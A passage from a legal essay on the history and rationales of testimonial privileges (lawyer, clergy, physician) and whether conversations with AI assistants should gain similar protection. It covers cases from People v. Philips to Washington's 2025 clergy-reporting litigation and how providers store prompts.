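# What privilege law suggests about protecting confidences told to AI assistants

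## What a privilege is, and why the law grants so few

A testimonial privilege is a rule that lets a person keep certain communications out of legal proceedings even when they are relevant. The best-known American privileges cover what people tell a lawyer, a member of the clergy, a psychotherapist or a spouse. People now type many of the same confidences into AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the law gives those exchanges no comparable protection. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has suggested creating an "AI privilege", as Roth and Wexler recount in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026). Whether that would be a good idea depends partly on what the older privileges are for, which lawyers have debated for some two hundred years.

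### The duty to testify

A privilege is an exception to the broad duty to give evidence. Lord Hardwicke, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, declared that the legal system "has a right to every man's evidence". *The Predominant or Primary Purpose Test* (2026), by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, places this remark near the start of the subject. Privileges hardly mattered at first, because the early common law disqualified whole classes of people from testifying. They became important as those disqualifications were abolished. American judges still begin with Hardwicke's maxim. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which created a federal privilege for psychotherapy, the U.S. Supreme Court started from a general duty to give whatever testimony one can and treated every exemption as exceptional.

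One reason for the suspicion is that a privilege keeps out evidence that may be both relevant and reliable. Most other rules that exclude evidence aim at accuracy, by keeping out rumour or material likely to mislead a jury. Wexler (2023) explains in *Ignorance of the Rules of Omission* that a privilege also reaches further than other rules of evidence. Most of those rules control only what the jury hears at trial, and the parties and the judge can still look at the excluded material. A privilege applies from discovery (the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from outsiders) through to hearings after a conviction, and the other side may never learn that anything is missing. The person who claims the privilege usually loses nothing by doing so, and all the harm falls on whoever needed the evidence.

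### Privilege, confidentiality and data protection

Readers new to the subject often confuse three kinds of legal protection. A privilege limits courts' power to compel disclosure. A duty of confidentiality forbids the confidant, the person or service to whom someone confides, to reveal or misuse the information, though a court order can usually override it. Data-protection law regulates how companies and others process records about people, including how long they keep the records and for what purposes.

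Wexler tells a story in which the attorney-client privilege and the duty of confidentiality worked together. Alton Logan spent twenty-six years in prison for a murder that another man had confessed to. That man's lawyer, Dale Coventry, kept the confession in a box under a bed because he believed both rules required silence. The duty would stop a lawyer from volunteering such a confession, and the privilege would stop a court from demanding it.

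Suppose a user admits to an AI assistant that they hid money during a divorce, and the company that runs the assistant stores the chat log. A duty of confidentiality could stop the company from passing the admission to a newspaper, and data-protection law might entitle the user to see the log or have it deleted. But if the other spouse's lawyer asks a judge to order the company to produce the log, neither protection is normally enough to prevent it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights of access and deletion and limits the purposes for which companies may use personal data, but it creates no evidentiary privilege for conversations with AI, as Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025).

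Wexler argues that American courts have repeatedly misread confidentiality statutes as blocking subpoenas, although the statutes do not expressly create a privilege. A legislature that wants to stop companies from misusing chat logs but still let courts obtain them would therefore do well to state both rules in the statute.

### How a privilege works

Suppose a shop owner tells a lawyer, in the lawyer's office, that she knew a stair was rotten before a customer fell through it. The customer sues and demands the lawyer's notes.

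The shop owner is the *holder* of the privilege, the person entitled to claim it or give it up. Early English courts treated the lawyer as the holder, because the privilege let a gentleman keep his word. Over time the privilege passed to the client and could be given up only with the client's consent, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

*Scope* is the set of communications that the privilege covers. It covers what the shop owner told the lawyer about the stair, because she said it in confidence and to get legal advice. It does not cover the stair itself, which the customer's expert may inspect, or anything she told the same lawyer purely as a friend.

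*Waiver* is the loss of a privilege through the holder's own conduct. If she forwards the lawyer's advice to a neighbour, she has probably waived the privilege. An *exception* removes a category of communications from protection even if the holder has done nothing to waive it. If she had asked the lawyer to help forge an inspection certificate, the crime-fraud exception would let the customer compel disclosure of that conversation.

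The requirement of confidence is one of two parts of privilege law that will cause trouble for assistants. Courts ask whether the speaker had privacy at the time and meant the matter to stay private afterwards, so people who talk business in a crowded diner lose protection. People do not lose protection through theft, however. Teaching notes from Indiana University give the example of a law firm whose hacked files appear online and remain privileged. The same notes report that courts have generally considered email and text messages secure enough to qualify.

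Privilege also depends on the purpose of the conversation. People often consult a lawyer for several reasons at once, and American courts disagree about how much the legal one must matter. Some require legal advice to be the primary purpose, while others require only that it be a significant one. The Supreme Court took a case that could have settled the question but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding it. Imwinkelried would instead ask whether the person would have spoken even without wanting legal advice. Any of these tests would be hard to apply to an assistant that helps one user with a contract, a rash and a failing marriage in one evening.

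Privileges also differ in strength. A judge weighs a *qualified* privilege against the need for evidence in each case, but not an *absolute* one. Holders can still waive even an absolute privilege, and courts can attach exceptions to it if they announce them beforehand. The Supreme Court has preferred absolute privileges for professional advice. It explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all", since people decide what to reveal long before any judge does the weighing.

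### How federal courts add to the list

In 1973 the Supreme Court sent Congress a draft code of evidence for the federal courts with thirteen rules on privilege, nine of them defining particular privileges. The Senate voted within two days to block the code. The draft seemed to widen the government's privileges while narrowing personal ones such as the marital privilege, and Congress was then fighting President Nixon over secrecy in Watergate. Congress eventually replaced all thirteen rules with one.

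Under the current wording of Federal Rule of Evidence 501, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 501. Privilege in General* (1975), claims of privilege are governed by the common law, as federal courts interpret it "in the light of reason and experience". The Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule can override the common law. In civil cases, state privilege law applies to any claim or defence that rests on state law.

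Courts can therefore still recognize new privileges. The Senate committee behind the compromise wanted them to do so case by case, and said that Congress did not mean to disapprove of the privileges in the rejected draft. The Supreme Court asks whether a proposed privilege "promotes sufficiently important interests to outweigh the need for probative evidence". "Experience" has come to mean largely what the states have done. When nearly all of them have enacted a privilege, the justices take that as evidence that it is workable and worth the loss of evidence in court. They tend to refuse claims that lack such support, as they did in 1990 when the University of Pennsylvania asked for a privilege covering academic peer review.

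Some states do not let courts create privileges. Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 501 Commentary* adopts California's position that a privilege does not exist without a statute. In principle, a federal judge could recognise a privilege for AI conversations without new legislation, while a Californian judge would need a statute. A federal judge looking for a consensus among the states would have found none in November 2025, when Robbins reported that no statute or settled practice defined such a privilege.

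### Bentham's objection

The "reason and experience" standard does not specify which interests are important enough to justify a privilege. Early English courts reasoned that a lawyer who revealed a client's secret committed treachery, and that a court should not force anyone to act immorally.

Jeremy Bentham, in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), thought the privilege between lawyer and client was nonsense. Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, cared above all that courts should reach correct decisions. He considered what would happen if lawyers had to repeat in court whatever their clients told them. An innocent client has nothing damaging to confess and so "cannot have any thing to fear from it". A guilty client will learn to say less and will get less help "in the way of concerting a false defence", which Bentham did not consider a loss. He thought the privilege between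 spouses was even worse, because it gave every criminal a safe accomplice at home.

The argument is strongest for a criminal trial with one clear question of guilt, and weaker in other cases. An innocent person may not know which facts are harmless, and may hide an embarrassing one that a lawyer could have explained. Many people see lawyers before they have done anything, to find out what the law allows. Roth and Wexler list this as one of the privilege's benefits, along with narrowing the gap between clients who know the law and clients who don't. A dispute over a contract or a child may have no guilty party.

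But no reply fully answers the objection. Some confidences are requests for help with wrongdoing, and the exception for crime and fraud is a concession to Bentham on this point. Roth and Wexler want existing privilege law to cover some legal conversations with chatbots, but they too accept that prosecutors should be able to obtain prompts in which a suspect in recent Florida shootings asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime.

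### Wigmore's four conditions and the utilitarian rationale

Bentham failed to get rid of privileges. John Henry Wigmore, the most influential American writer on evidence, shared most of Bentham's views and chose a more modest strategy, which was to make privileges difficult to justify. Wigmore's treatise, first published in 1904, laid down four conditions, all of which a privilege must meet:

1. The communication was made in confidence that it would stay private.
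2. Confidence is essential to the relationship.
3. The community wants the relationship "sedulously fostered".
4. Disclosure would do the relationship more harm than the evidence would do good in deciding the case correctly.

These conditions belong to the *utilitarian rationale*, the view that a privilege is justified when secrecy brings about useful disclosures that would not otherwise be made. If a client would have kept quiet without the privilege, the courts lose no evidence by granting it, because there would have been no statement to subpoena. The Supreme Court has reasoned this way many times. In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), on whether the attorney-client privilege continues after the client's death, the majority called the loss of evidence "more apparent than real".

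Whether a privilege is worthwhile then depends on how many people would have spoken without it. Suppose a hundred clients admit something damaging under a privilege, and seventy of them would have done so anyway. The privilege has produced thirty extra candid consultations and hidden seventy statements that courts could otherwise have used. Nobody knows the figures for most relationships. Wigmore suspected that a privilege often added few disclosures, and found it "ludicrous" that a seriously ill patient would keep symptoms from a doctor for fear of a lawsuit that might never come.

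Later doubts are similar. The theory holds only if people know about privilege and care about it when they decide what to say. That is plausible for a client whose lawyer explains the rule, but much less so for a married couple. Wexler cites Imwinkelried's survey of empirical studies that question whether even lawyers' clients, particularly companies, depend on the privilege as much as the theory implies. The Supreme Court has been inconsistent about the theory. When President Nixon claimed a privilege for conversations with advisers, the justices answered that advisers were unlikely to be less candid because of the rare chance that a prosecutor might want the record. The same reasoning could apply to most clients and patients.

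A court that takes the test seriously may abolish an existing privilege, as New Mexico's Supreme Court did in 2019 with the privilege for confidential communications between spouses. The majority wrote that the privilege's traditional justifications "seem little more than soaring rhetoric and legally irrelevant sentimentality" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Spousal communication privilege 'has outlived its useful life,' state supreme court says*). The court reinstated the privilege a year later. Imwinkelried, in *State v. Gutierrez Abolishing the Spousal Communications Privilege* (2023), agrees with the original majority that the utilitarian case for the privilege was weak, because most spouses would confide in each other without it.

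According to WestlawNext Canada, a legal publisher's blog, the Supreme Court of Canada adopted the four conditions in 1991 as a general test for deciding, case by case, whether a communication deserves protection, and a claimant must satisfy all four. A user seeking this protection for a conversation with an assistant might meet the first condition fairly easily. The second would require evidence that people hold back when they have no privilege, and Robbins doubts that such evidence exists, since users already tell unprotected services a great deal.

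### The dignitary and relational rationales

Most lawyers are reluctant to see a wife forced to repeat in court what her husband told her in bed, though the spousal privilege would be hard to defend if only candour were at stake. One proposed explanation is the *dignitary rationale*, the view that forcing a confidence into the open wrongs the person, whatever the effect on candour. Imwinkelried has built the fullest modern version, which he calls "humanistic". According to Wexler, it rests on rights of privacy and on autonomy over important life choices. People often need to talk to someone to make such choices well, and the state should leave them a private space to do so.

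Thomas Krattenmaker made a broader argument in 1973, against the draft rules then before Congress. Harvard's *Privileges in General*, a law-school commentary, reprints it at length. Krattenmaker defines privacy as control over who learns what about oneself. He considers secrecy alone to be worth little, since someone locked in a closet has plenty of secrecy but no privacy. A judge who rejects a claim of privilege takes away the claimant's control over who learns the information and when. This argument applies whether or not the confidant has a licence, so Krattenmaker proposed a qualified privilege for anyone in a position of close personal trust, including roommates and parents.

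The breadth of a dignitary theory is both its appeal and its difficulty. Wexler observes that people who can pay for lawyers and psychiatrists can shield their confidences, while those who can only afford to confide in friends and family generally cannot. A dignitary theory offers no obvious justification for this difference, but it also offers no obvious limit on which relationships to protect. The Harvard commentary asks why, if privilege rests on dignity, the law protects husbands and wives but not best friends, or a grandmother and her grandson. It suggests, more cynically, that the present list of privileges may simply reflect which groups had influence.

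One way of drawing the line is the *relational rationale*, the view that law should protect certain relationships of trust and the duties the confidant owes in them. Its supporters understand it differently. Beauchamp (2025) defends the spousal privilege as recognising "the communal nature of personhood", and would extend protection to other relationships of similar depth. Eileen Scallen, whom Wexler cites, looks to fiduciary law, which governs people who must act loyally in someone else's interest. A fiduciary who reveals a secret has already betrayed the person who confided it, and a privilege at least prevents the fiduciary from betraying them again on the witness stand.

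Robbins emphasises enforceable duties. Lawyers can lose their licences and therapists answer to a professional board, whereas an assistant has no licence to lose and its provider can rewrite the terms of service. Robbins concludes that an assistant may perform some of a therapist's functions without being in any relationship that the law could protect. This conclusion is sound for the software but less secure for the company behind it, which is a legal person that can owe duties and pay damages for breaking them. Robbins recommends that legislatures impose some duties on providers, including limits on how long they keep sensitive conversations and what they do with them. Strong enough duties would remove part of the case against a privilege, but the lack of a human relationship would remain an objection.

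The three rationales lead to the same answer for lawyers but to different answers in almost every other case. The answers in the table are inferences from each theory, and individual writers would dispute some of them.

| Rationale | Whom it covers | Which exceptions it tolerates | Whether the confidant may use the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | People who would hold back without a privilege, in relationships the community values | Exceptions fixed in advance that deter few people; no weighing case by case | Yes, unless the use itself makes people hold back |
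| Dignitary | People who confide private matters, arguably including those who confide in friends | Exceptions for serious competing needs, which a judge may weigh in each case | Only as far as the speaker has agreed |
| Relational | People whose confidant owes them loyalty, or shares a comparably deep bond | Exceptions that match the limits of the confidant's own duties, such as a therapist's duty to act on a threat of violence | Only to serve the person who confided |

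The issue in the last column seldom arose in traditional privilege law, because a priest or a lawyer had few ways to profit from a secret without betraying it. An AI provider has several. They are usually called *secondary use*, meaning any use of a disclosure beyond answering the user, such as training, advertising or sale. On a strictly utilitarian view, a secondary use that users never notice does no harm, because it deters nobody from confiding. A dignitary theorist would call the same hidden use a wrong, since the user has lost control without knowing it. On the relational view, it resembles a lawyer trading shares on a client's secret, and would be objectionable even if the client lost no money.

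### What happens to a prompt

How much of this applies to assistants depends on technical facts. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* (2026) explains most of them for lawyers and judges.

Encryption protects a user's prompt from eavesdroppers on the network as it travels to the provider's servers, but it does not protect the prompt from the provider. The servers split the text into small units called tokens and turn them into numbers for the model to work on. This conversion is reversible and does not hide the text, so the provider has access to the content while its machines produce the reply.

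A model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed while it answers. The chat log may remain afterward, but whether it does and for how long depends on the provider's policy and the product the user has chosen.

A provider can select stored conversations for a later training run, which does alter the model's parameters. The Bar Association considers it very unlikely that another user could then extract one person's confidence from the model, because a sentence that occurs once among trillions of words leaves only a faint statistical trace. It adds that lawyers should stop thinking of a query as a meaningful disclosure. That is persuasive about other users, but the provider can read the log without extracting anything from the model, and the association itself expects many disputes to be about the log.

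Some assistants have a saved memory, which stores facts about a user, such as a diagnosis or the name of an estranged brother, and supplies them to the model in later conversations without training the model on them. A confidence can therefore resurface in a later conversation about something else.

The terms vary widely between products. As the Bar Association described them in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, exclude their business products from training by default, while consumers have to opt out. Under the consumer terms it announced in August 2025, Anthropic may keep conversations for up to five years if the user does not opt out. Its commercial customers can obtain zero data retention, under which Anthropic discards each prompt as soon as it has processed it. An employee with a corporate account and a student with a free one can therefore type the same sentence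 to the same model and leave very different records, so Wexler's complaint that people with money get more secrecy applies here too.

Even if a company has firmly promised to delete its logs, a court can order it to preserve records for a lawsuit. The order suspends the company's usual deletion schedule for any logs that still exist when the court issues it.

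## The priest's silence: People v. Philips (1813) and later child-abuse reporting laws

The American privilege for religious confession began with a case about stolen jewellery. In 1813 James Keating, a parishioner of St. Peter's Church in New York City, reported the theft to the police, then got his property back and tried to withdraw the complaint. Fearing arrest, he admitted that his priest, Father Anthony Kohlmann, had arranged the return. Prosecutors had other evidence against Daniel and Mary Philips, two immigrants in the same parish, and charged them with receiving stolen goods. They called Kohlmann to say who had handed over the jewellery, but he refused. He said that answering would make him "a traitor to my church, to my sacred ministry and to my God" (Hetrick, 2021, *The Origins of Accommodation*). According to *The Seal of Confession and Priest-Penitent Privilege*, by the U.S.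 Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), he would have testified willingly if he had learned the names another way.

The district attorney wanted to drop the case, but the church's lay trustees insisted on a trial because they hoped for a public ruling that would protect the confessional. Hetrick takes this account from Walter Walsh, who wrote a long history of the case. The trustees' insistence would explain why a petty theft led to such a thorough argument about religious freedom. The account also means that the prosecution lost little by the ruling.

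William Sampson, a Protestant exile from Ireland, led the argument for the priest's silence and published the proceedings the same year under the title *The Catholic question in America*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *People v. Philips (1813)*, he relied on the common law and the religious-liberty clause of New York's constitution, and the prosecution replied that Catholic clergy were asking for a special privilege that could endanger the peace and safety of the state.

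De Witt Clinton, the mayor of New York, heard the case with the city recorder and two aldermen. All four were Protestants, and they unanimously sided with Kohlmann. Ristuccia (2024), in *The Priesthood of All Citizens*, reports that they consulted Kohlmann's testimony and documents from the theology faculties of six Catholic universities to understand Catholic doctrine.

Witnesses did not have to confess to crimes that would stain their reputations, and Clinton thought their consciences deserved at least as much respect. A priest who testified would break the canons of his church and lose his office. Clinton also argued that Catholics could no longer practise penance if courts could make priests repeat confessions, and that the constitution promised them religious freedom, which he distinguished from mere toleration.

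The case was a weak precedent because Clinton presided over a city court and English common law offered little support for the privilege. *Communications to Clergymen* (1968) found no other recorded case under state law in which a court had recognised the privilege without a statute. Lawyers still dispute the case's constitutional importance. *The Origins and Historical Understanding of Free Exercise of Religion* (McConnell, 1990) treats it as early evidence that freedom of religion can require exemptions from ordinary laws. Justice Antonin Scalia called it "weak authority" in 1997.

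### From the priest's duty to the penitent's need

Four years after Philips, the same argument failed for a Protestant. In October 1816, Christian Smith of Staten Island caught a neighbour, Bornt Lake, stealing walnuts from his tree. Smith chased Lake with a hunting gun, they struggled, and the gun went off and killed Lake as he ran. Smith sent for Peter Van Pelt, a Dutch Reformed pastor, from jail and talked with him several times. The prosecution called Van Pelt at the murder trial, and he was willing to testify.

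Smith's lawyers cited Philips and argued that the rule should not depend on a prisoner's denomination. Justice William Van Ness disagreed. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Christian Smith, 1817*, Van Ness distinguished a confession made to a priest as a religious rite from a talk with a minister "merely as a friend or adviser". The court heard the pastor's evidence, which turned out to help Smith, and the jury acquitted him after seven hours.

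Smith wanted much the same thing from his pastor as a Catholic wants from a priest. Ristuccia notes that Smith had asked for Van Pelt specifically in order to confess to a minister. He lost the argument because Van Pelt's church did not require confession or bind the pastor to silence. On this reasoning, the privilege existed to spare the confidant from choosing between his church's rule of silence and the court's demand for testimony, and it protected the person confessing only if the church had such a rule.

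New York's legislature wrote Van Ness's distinction into a statute in 1828, alongside a new privilege for doctors. The statute barred clergy of any denomination from disclosing confessions made to them in their professional role and "in the course of discipline" that their denomination required. The commissioners who drafted the law said they were endorsing the distinction, and Ristuccia shows that they borrowed some of Van Ness's wording, although some later scholars have read "any denomination" as a rejection of Smith. In Ristuccia's view, the statute had no holder in the modern sense, because the clergy could not testify whatever they or the penitent wanted. California's 1851 version let the penitent consent to the testimony.

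By then Missouri, Michigan and Wisconsin had copied the New York text word for word. In 1950 only about half of American jurisdictions had a clergy privilege. Nearly all the others had adopted one by 1970, and today all fifty states and the District of Columbia have one.

The purpose of the privilege changed as it spread. The draft federal code that Congress set aside in the 1970s included a privilege for any private communication with a member of the clergy acting as a spiritual adviser. The privilege covered marriage counselling and "the handling of personality problems", and only the penitent could claim it. The drafters defended it with the same reasons they gave for a psychotherapist's privilege. About thirty states now have similar wording. In 1980 Chief Justice Warren Burger justified the privilege by "the human need to disclose to a spiritual counselor" and did not mention the priest's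 conscience.

Today a court would almost certainly exclude Van Pelt's evidence, even though he was willing to give it. In 1958 a federal appeals court refused to let a Lutheran minister testify, although he too was willing.

But a privilege that belongs only to the penitent does not fully solve the priest's problem. The penitent can waive it, while the seal of confession in Catholic law forbids a priest to reveal what a penitent has confessed, even with the penitent's permission. A waiver can therefore put a priest back in Kohlmann's position. Ristuccia counts six states that avoid this by making the priest a holder of the privilege too.

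### Who counts as clergy, and what counts as a confession

Once the privilege rested on the penitent's need for spiritual help, courts had to decide who could supply it. The draft federal rule named ministers, priests, rabbis and "similar" officials of a religious organisation, and included anyone the speaker reasonably believed to be one. This definition is much harder to apply when a church has no ordained clergy. An Indiana court ruled in 1881 that an elder in the Disciples of Christ was not a minister, but Iowa's highest court ruled in 1917 that Presbyterian ruling elders were. In 2021 a Pennsylvania court declined to decide without a trial whether Jehovah's Witness elders qualify. Many Protestants hold that all believers are priests, and a court that took this literally would have to protect almost any religious conversation.

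Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to take a "moral inventory" and admit their wrongs to another person, which is close to what a penitent does. In 2002 a federal appeals court nevertheless refused to apply the clergy privilege to confidences between members. The speaker may have needed to tell someone, but the listeners held no religious office.

The conversation must also be private, and the speaker must be seeking spiritual help. Courts applying the older, narrower statutes refused to protect a prayer request, an interview for church membership and a pastor's attempt to reconcile a quarrelling couple. Modern statutes would cover more of these, but the purpose of the conversation still matters. In a case described by Church Law & Tax, a publication for church administrators, a priest testified that a man had come to apologise for burgling the priest's house. The man said he had only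 wanted the priest to call a lawyer. The appeals court did not need to decide whose account was right, since neither described a request for spiritual advice. In a 2016 Louisiana case, the judges considered whether the speaker had been inside a confessional booth.

Judges often settle these questions by asking testifying clergy what their church requires, but the clergy may not know. One pastor had searched the internet to find out whether he could reveal a confession.

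All this makes the privilege less dependable than one might expect from fifty statutes. Ristuccia cites Christine Bartholomew's study of 324 published opinions, which estimates that clergy privilege claims succeeded about 26 percent of the time in the two decades before 2017, compared with about 75 percent before 1950. Published opinions are a skewed sample because they omit conversations that nobody tried to bring into court, and broader statutes may attract weaker claims. Still, a penitent who expected absolute protection would often have been wrong.

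A person who typed a confession into an AI assistant would probably not meet the first requirement of the clergy privilege, because software is not an official of a religious organisation and few courts would find it reasonable to believe otherwise. An app that passed messages on to a pastor would be a closer case.

### Washington's reporting law

The most serious challenge to the privilege has come from child-abuse reporting laws, which require certain people, such as teachers and nurses, to tell the authorities when they suspect abuse. These laws require more of a confidant than a subpoena does, because the confidant must come forward without being asked. A privilege against testifying does not by itself excuse anyone from reporting, so legislatures have to decide whether to add an exemption.

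Most states list clergy as mandatory reporters. About twenty-five exempt what clergy learn in confession, and The Daily World, a newspaper in Washington State, counts seven that do not. Washington had required clergy to report only abuse by people they supervised, and had exempted privileged conversations. State Senator Noel Frame considered this a loophole. According to Canopy Forum's *Washington State and the Priest-Penitent Privilege Redux*, Frame cited a federal study that listed Washington among a handful of jurisdictions that did not generally require clergy to report.

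Frame's bill, Senate Bill 5375, made clergy of all faiths mandatory reporters with no exception for confession. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on May 2, 2025, and it was due to take effect on July 27. A priest who failed to report could face up to 364 days in jail and a fine of up to $5,000. One co-sponsor acknowledged that the bill might conflict with church rules and said of the churches, "I believe they can change their rules."

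Eleven Catholic clergy sued on May 29, among them Archbishop Paul Etienne of Seattle and the bishops of Spokane and Yakima. The federal government intervened on their side, and Orthodox churches brought a similar case. The Catholic plaintiffs did not object to reporting in general. Their dioceses already required church personnel to report suspected abuse unless a priest learned of it only in confession, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Etienne v. Ferguson*.

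On July 18 Judge David Estudillo blocked the state from applying the law to confessions in the three dioceses. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains that the seal forbids a priest to discuss a confession outside the sacrament, even with the penitent, and requires him to try not to remember it. A priest who directly violates the seal incurs automatic excommunication and, the plaintiffs believe, risks eternal damnation. The plaintiffs told the court that they would accept criminal penalties rather than comply.

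That burden alone did not decide the case, because under current federal doctrine a state may generally burden religious practice with a law that is neutral and applies to everyone. If the law treats comparable secular conduct better, the state must show that the law serves an interest of the highest order by the least restrictive means. Estudillo found such unequal treatment because, at about the same time as the legislature removed the exemption for clergy, it exempted lawyers employed by universities from reporting what they learned while representing clients. Both exemptions could leave an abused child unprotected, and the state could not explain why only the lawyers should have one. The state also could not easily show that it needed to make clergy report what they heard in confession, since about twenty-five other states had required clergy to report abuse but exempted confessions.

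Estudillo's reasoning was narrower than Clinton's. The order leaves open whether a state could require priests to report confessions if it withdrew the exemption from lawyers as well as clergy.

*Washington will not require priests to report child abuse disclosed in confession* (Cornfield, 2025) reported on October 10 that the state had agreed to settle, and the court made the agreement a final judgment on October 14. The state and its county prosecutors may not enforce the reporting duty for what clergy learn in Catholic confession or in any other communication covered by the state's clergy privilege, but clergy must still report abuse they learn about in other ways. The parties gave up their right to appeal. The state pays none of the plaintiffs' legal fees, and the Washington State Attorney General's Office noted that the legislature may still amend the law.

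The settlement ties the exemption to a privilege statute that still uses New York's 1828 phrase about discipline "enjoined" by the church. A Washington pastor who hears about abuse in an informal conversation may therefore have to ask the question Smith's judges asked about Van Pelt.

The policy argument depends largely on how abusers would respond. The USCCB predicts that if priests had to report crimes, penitents would stop confessing them. The law would then produce no new reports, and priests would lose the chance to urge an abuser to go to the police. This prediction is plausible for abusers who know the law, but the bishops give no figures to support it. Etienne told the court that a priest could also invite the penitent to talk again outside confession, where the duty to report would apply, but an abuser can decline.

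The argument is weaker for victims. The seal also covers a child who tells a priest about being abused, who may have no reason to fear a report or may hope that an adult will act. Exempting only what abusers say about themselves would answer that objection, but it would not help the priest, whose church forbids him to disclose what either the abuser or the child says.

### A confidant with no vow to break

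Kohlmann's claim depended on a duty that the state had not created and could not change. His church ordered him to be silent, and the court ordered him to speak. In practice, if the priest is the only person who knows and will go to jail rather than answer, the court punishes him for his faith and still does not get the evidence.

Neither point applies to an AI assistant. The law does not treat software as having a conscience, and an employee who copies a chat log for a court breaks no vow and risks no excommunication. Courts do not excuse a company from producing records because an employee dislikes the task. The evidence also does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk, because the provider may have the exact words on a server.

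The constitutional argument that won in Washington would not help most users either. Estudillo compared clergy with lawyers because the law burdened a religious practice. Someone who tells an assistant about an affair or a debt is not usually practising a religion, so a state could protect conversations with lawyers without giving the same protection to conversations with assistants.

The law can protect the confessing person's interest even when the confidant has no interest of their own at stake. The Lutheran minister in 1958 was willing to testify, and the court still excluded the conversation. Most states' clergy privileges now work this way, so an assistant's lack of conscience does not rule out protecting its users. A dignitary theorist would go further and say that Smith suffered the same wrong as a Catholic whose priest was forced to testify. But the clergy privilege protects that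 interest only when the listener holds a religious office, so the members of Alcoholics Anonymous could not rely on it.

A privilege also does not necessarily protect the speaker outside court. In 2001 New York's highest court ruled that Chani Lightman, an Orthodox Jewish woman, could not sue two rabbis who she said had revealed her confidences, even if what they disclosed was privileged. Colb (2001), in *Suing Clergy for Divulging Confidences*, objected that this rule undermines the private spiritual counselling that the privilege is supposed to encourage. An AI user with a privilege but no enforceable right to confidentiality would be in a similar position.

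Priests fit the relational rationale unusually well, because their duty of silence is older than the privilege and they face severe penalties for breaking it. An AI provider's duty of silence would have to come from a contract or a statute. A legislature that created one could include exceptions, such as for court orders or for a child in danger, so that no one at the company would have to choose, as Kohlmann did, between obeying a court and keeping a confidence.

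## The doctor's privilege: New York's 1828 statute and the exceptions that shrank it

The New York code of 1828 that protected confessions to clergy also protected what patients told their doctors. English judges had refused doctors a privilege since 1776, when the House of Lords tried Elizabeth Chudleigh, the Duchess of Kingston, for bigamy. The prosecution had to show that she was already married to a naval officer named Hervey, so it called her surgeon, Caesar Hawkins, who had been present at the birth of the couple's child.

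Hawkins said he did not know how much of what he had learned in "a confidential Trust in my Profession" he could honourably reveal. Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, replied that a surgeon who volunteered such secrets would commit "a Breach of Honour", but that nobody would blame one who answered in court because the law required it (Maehle, *Preserving Confidentiality or Obstructing Justice?*). None of the other lords objected. Hawkins testified, and the Lords found the duchess guilty.

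Mansfield's answer works if honour means reputation, since a surgeon's reputation doesn't suffer when everyone knows he had no choice. It would not have helped Father Kohlmann, whose church did not accept compulsion as an excuse.

Most English courts followed Mansfield, although one judge said in 1792 that the lack of a medical privilege was sometimes "much to be lamented". A Scottish court held in 1851 that secrecy was part of a doctor's contract with a patient. A Scottish patient could therefore sue a doctor for gossiping, but could not stop the doctor from testifying.

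### New York's statute and its imitators

New York's statute barred physicians and surgeons from disclosing what they learned while attending a patient professionally, if they had needed the information to treat the patient. The commissioners who drafted it gave two reasons. First, they thought the sick deserved confidentiality even more than legal clients, who already had it when preparing for court, because people who feared exposure would go without treatment. Second, they doubted that forced testimony would be reliable, since a doctor might conceal the truth out of a sense of honour. If they were right about that, the courts lost less evidence than it appeared.

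Wilkinson (2020) argues in *Codification and the Origins of Physician-Patient Privilege* that doctors had little to do with the statute. Legal reformers were trying to replace the judge-made common law with written codes, and Wilkinson sees the privilege as an accidental by-product of their efforts to simplify court procedure. William Sampson, the lawyer who had defended Kohlmann's silence, was one of these reformers. Maehle puts more weight on the relative power of the medical and legal professions.

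The privilege's spread supports Wilkinson, at least partly. Twenty states and territories had similar statutes by 1889, and twenty-five by 1895. Frederick Stimson argued in 1903 that states that had adopted written codes were more likely to have the privilege than states that kept to the common law. When a doctor in the Illinois legislature proposed the privilege in 1897, the bill died in committee after an elderly lawyer denounced it. But the two explanations are compatible, because a profession with little influence might get a privilege only when lawyers happened to be rewriting the statutes.

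In *The Medical Privilege in the Federal Courts*, Broun (2004) counted forty-one states and the District of Columbia with a general doctor's privilege. Hawkins had spoken of his own honour, but in modern versions the privilege usually belongs to the patient. In Hawaii, a doctor may claim it "only on behalf of the patient", according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 504 Commentary*.

### The exceptions

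By the 1890s American lawyers were complaining that the privilege helped people cheat insurance companies. A doctor in New York could not tell a court that a patient had been a habitual drunkard, or what the patient had died of. Courts and legislatures responded to such complaints by making exceptions.

The most important exception, the *patient-litigant exception*, removes the privilege over a condition that patients put in issue in a lawsuit. Suppose a man says that a tram accident ruined his back, but his doctor had treated him for the same pain a year earlier. If he could keep the doctor from testifying, he could collect damages for an injury he already had. William Purrington, a New York barrister, complained that plaintiffs were doing this. Courts came to hold that patients who sued for malpractice or personal injury, and described their condition in court, could not keep their doctors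 from testifying. They did so out of fairness to the defendant, and because the patient had chosen to bring the subject up.

The exception is harder to apply when the injury is emotional, since almost anyone who sues an employer can claim to have suffered distress. Federal judges have had to decide how much of a claim is enough to lose the privilege for psychotherapy, and Broun sorts their answers into three rules:

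- Under the broad rule, patients lose the privilege as soon as they claim damages for emotional distress. A Pennsylvania court said that letting a plaintiff hide behind the privilege would offend "the most basic sense of fairness and justice".
- Under the in-between rule, they lose it when they plan to offer expert evidence about their mental condition. A judge in Illinois protected the records of a woman who sued for sex discrimination, because she claimed only negative emotions and agreed not to present evidence of distress that needed treatment.
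- Under the narrow rule, they lose it only by calling their own therapist or testifying about what they told the therapist.

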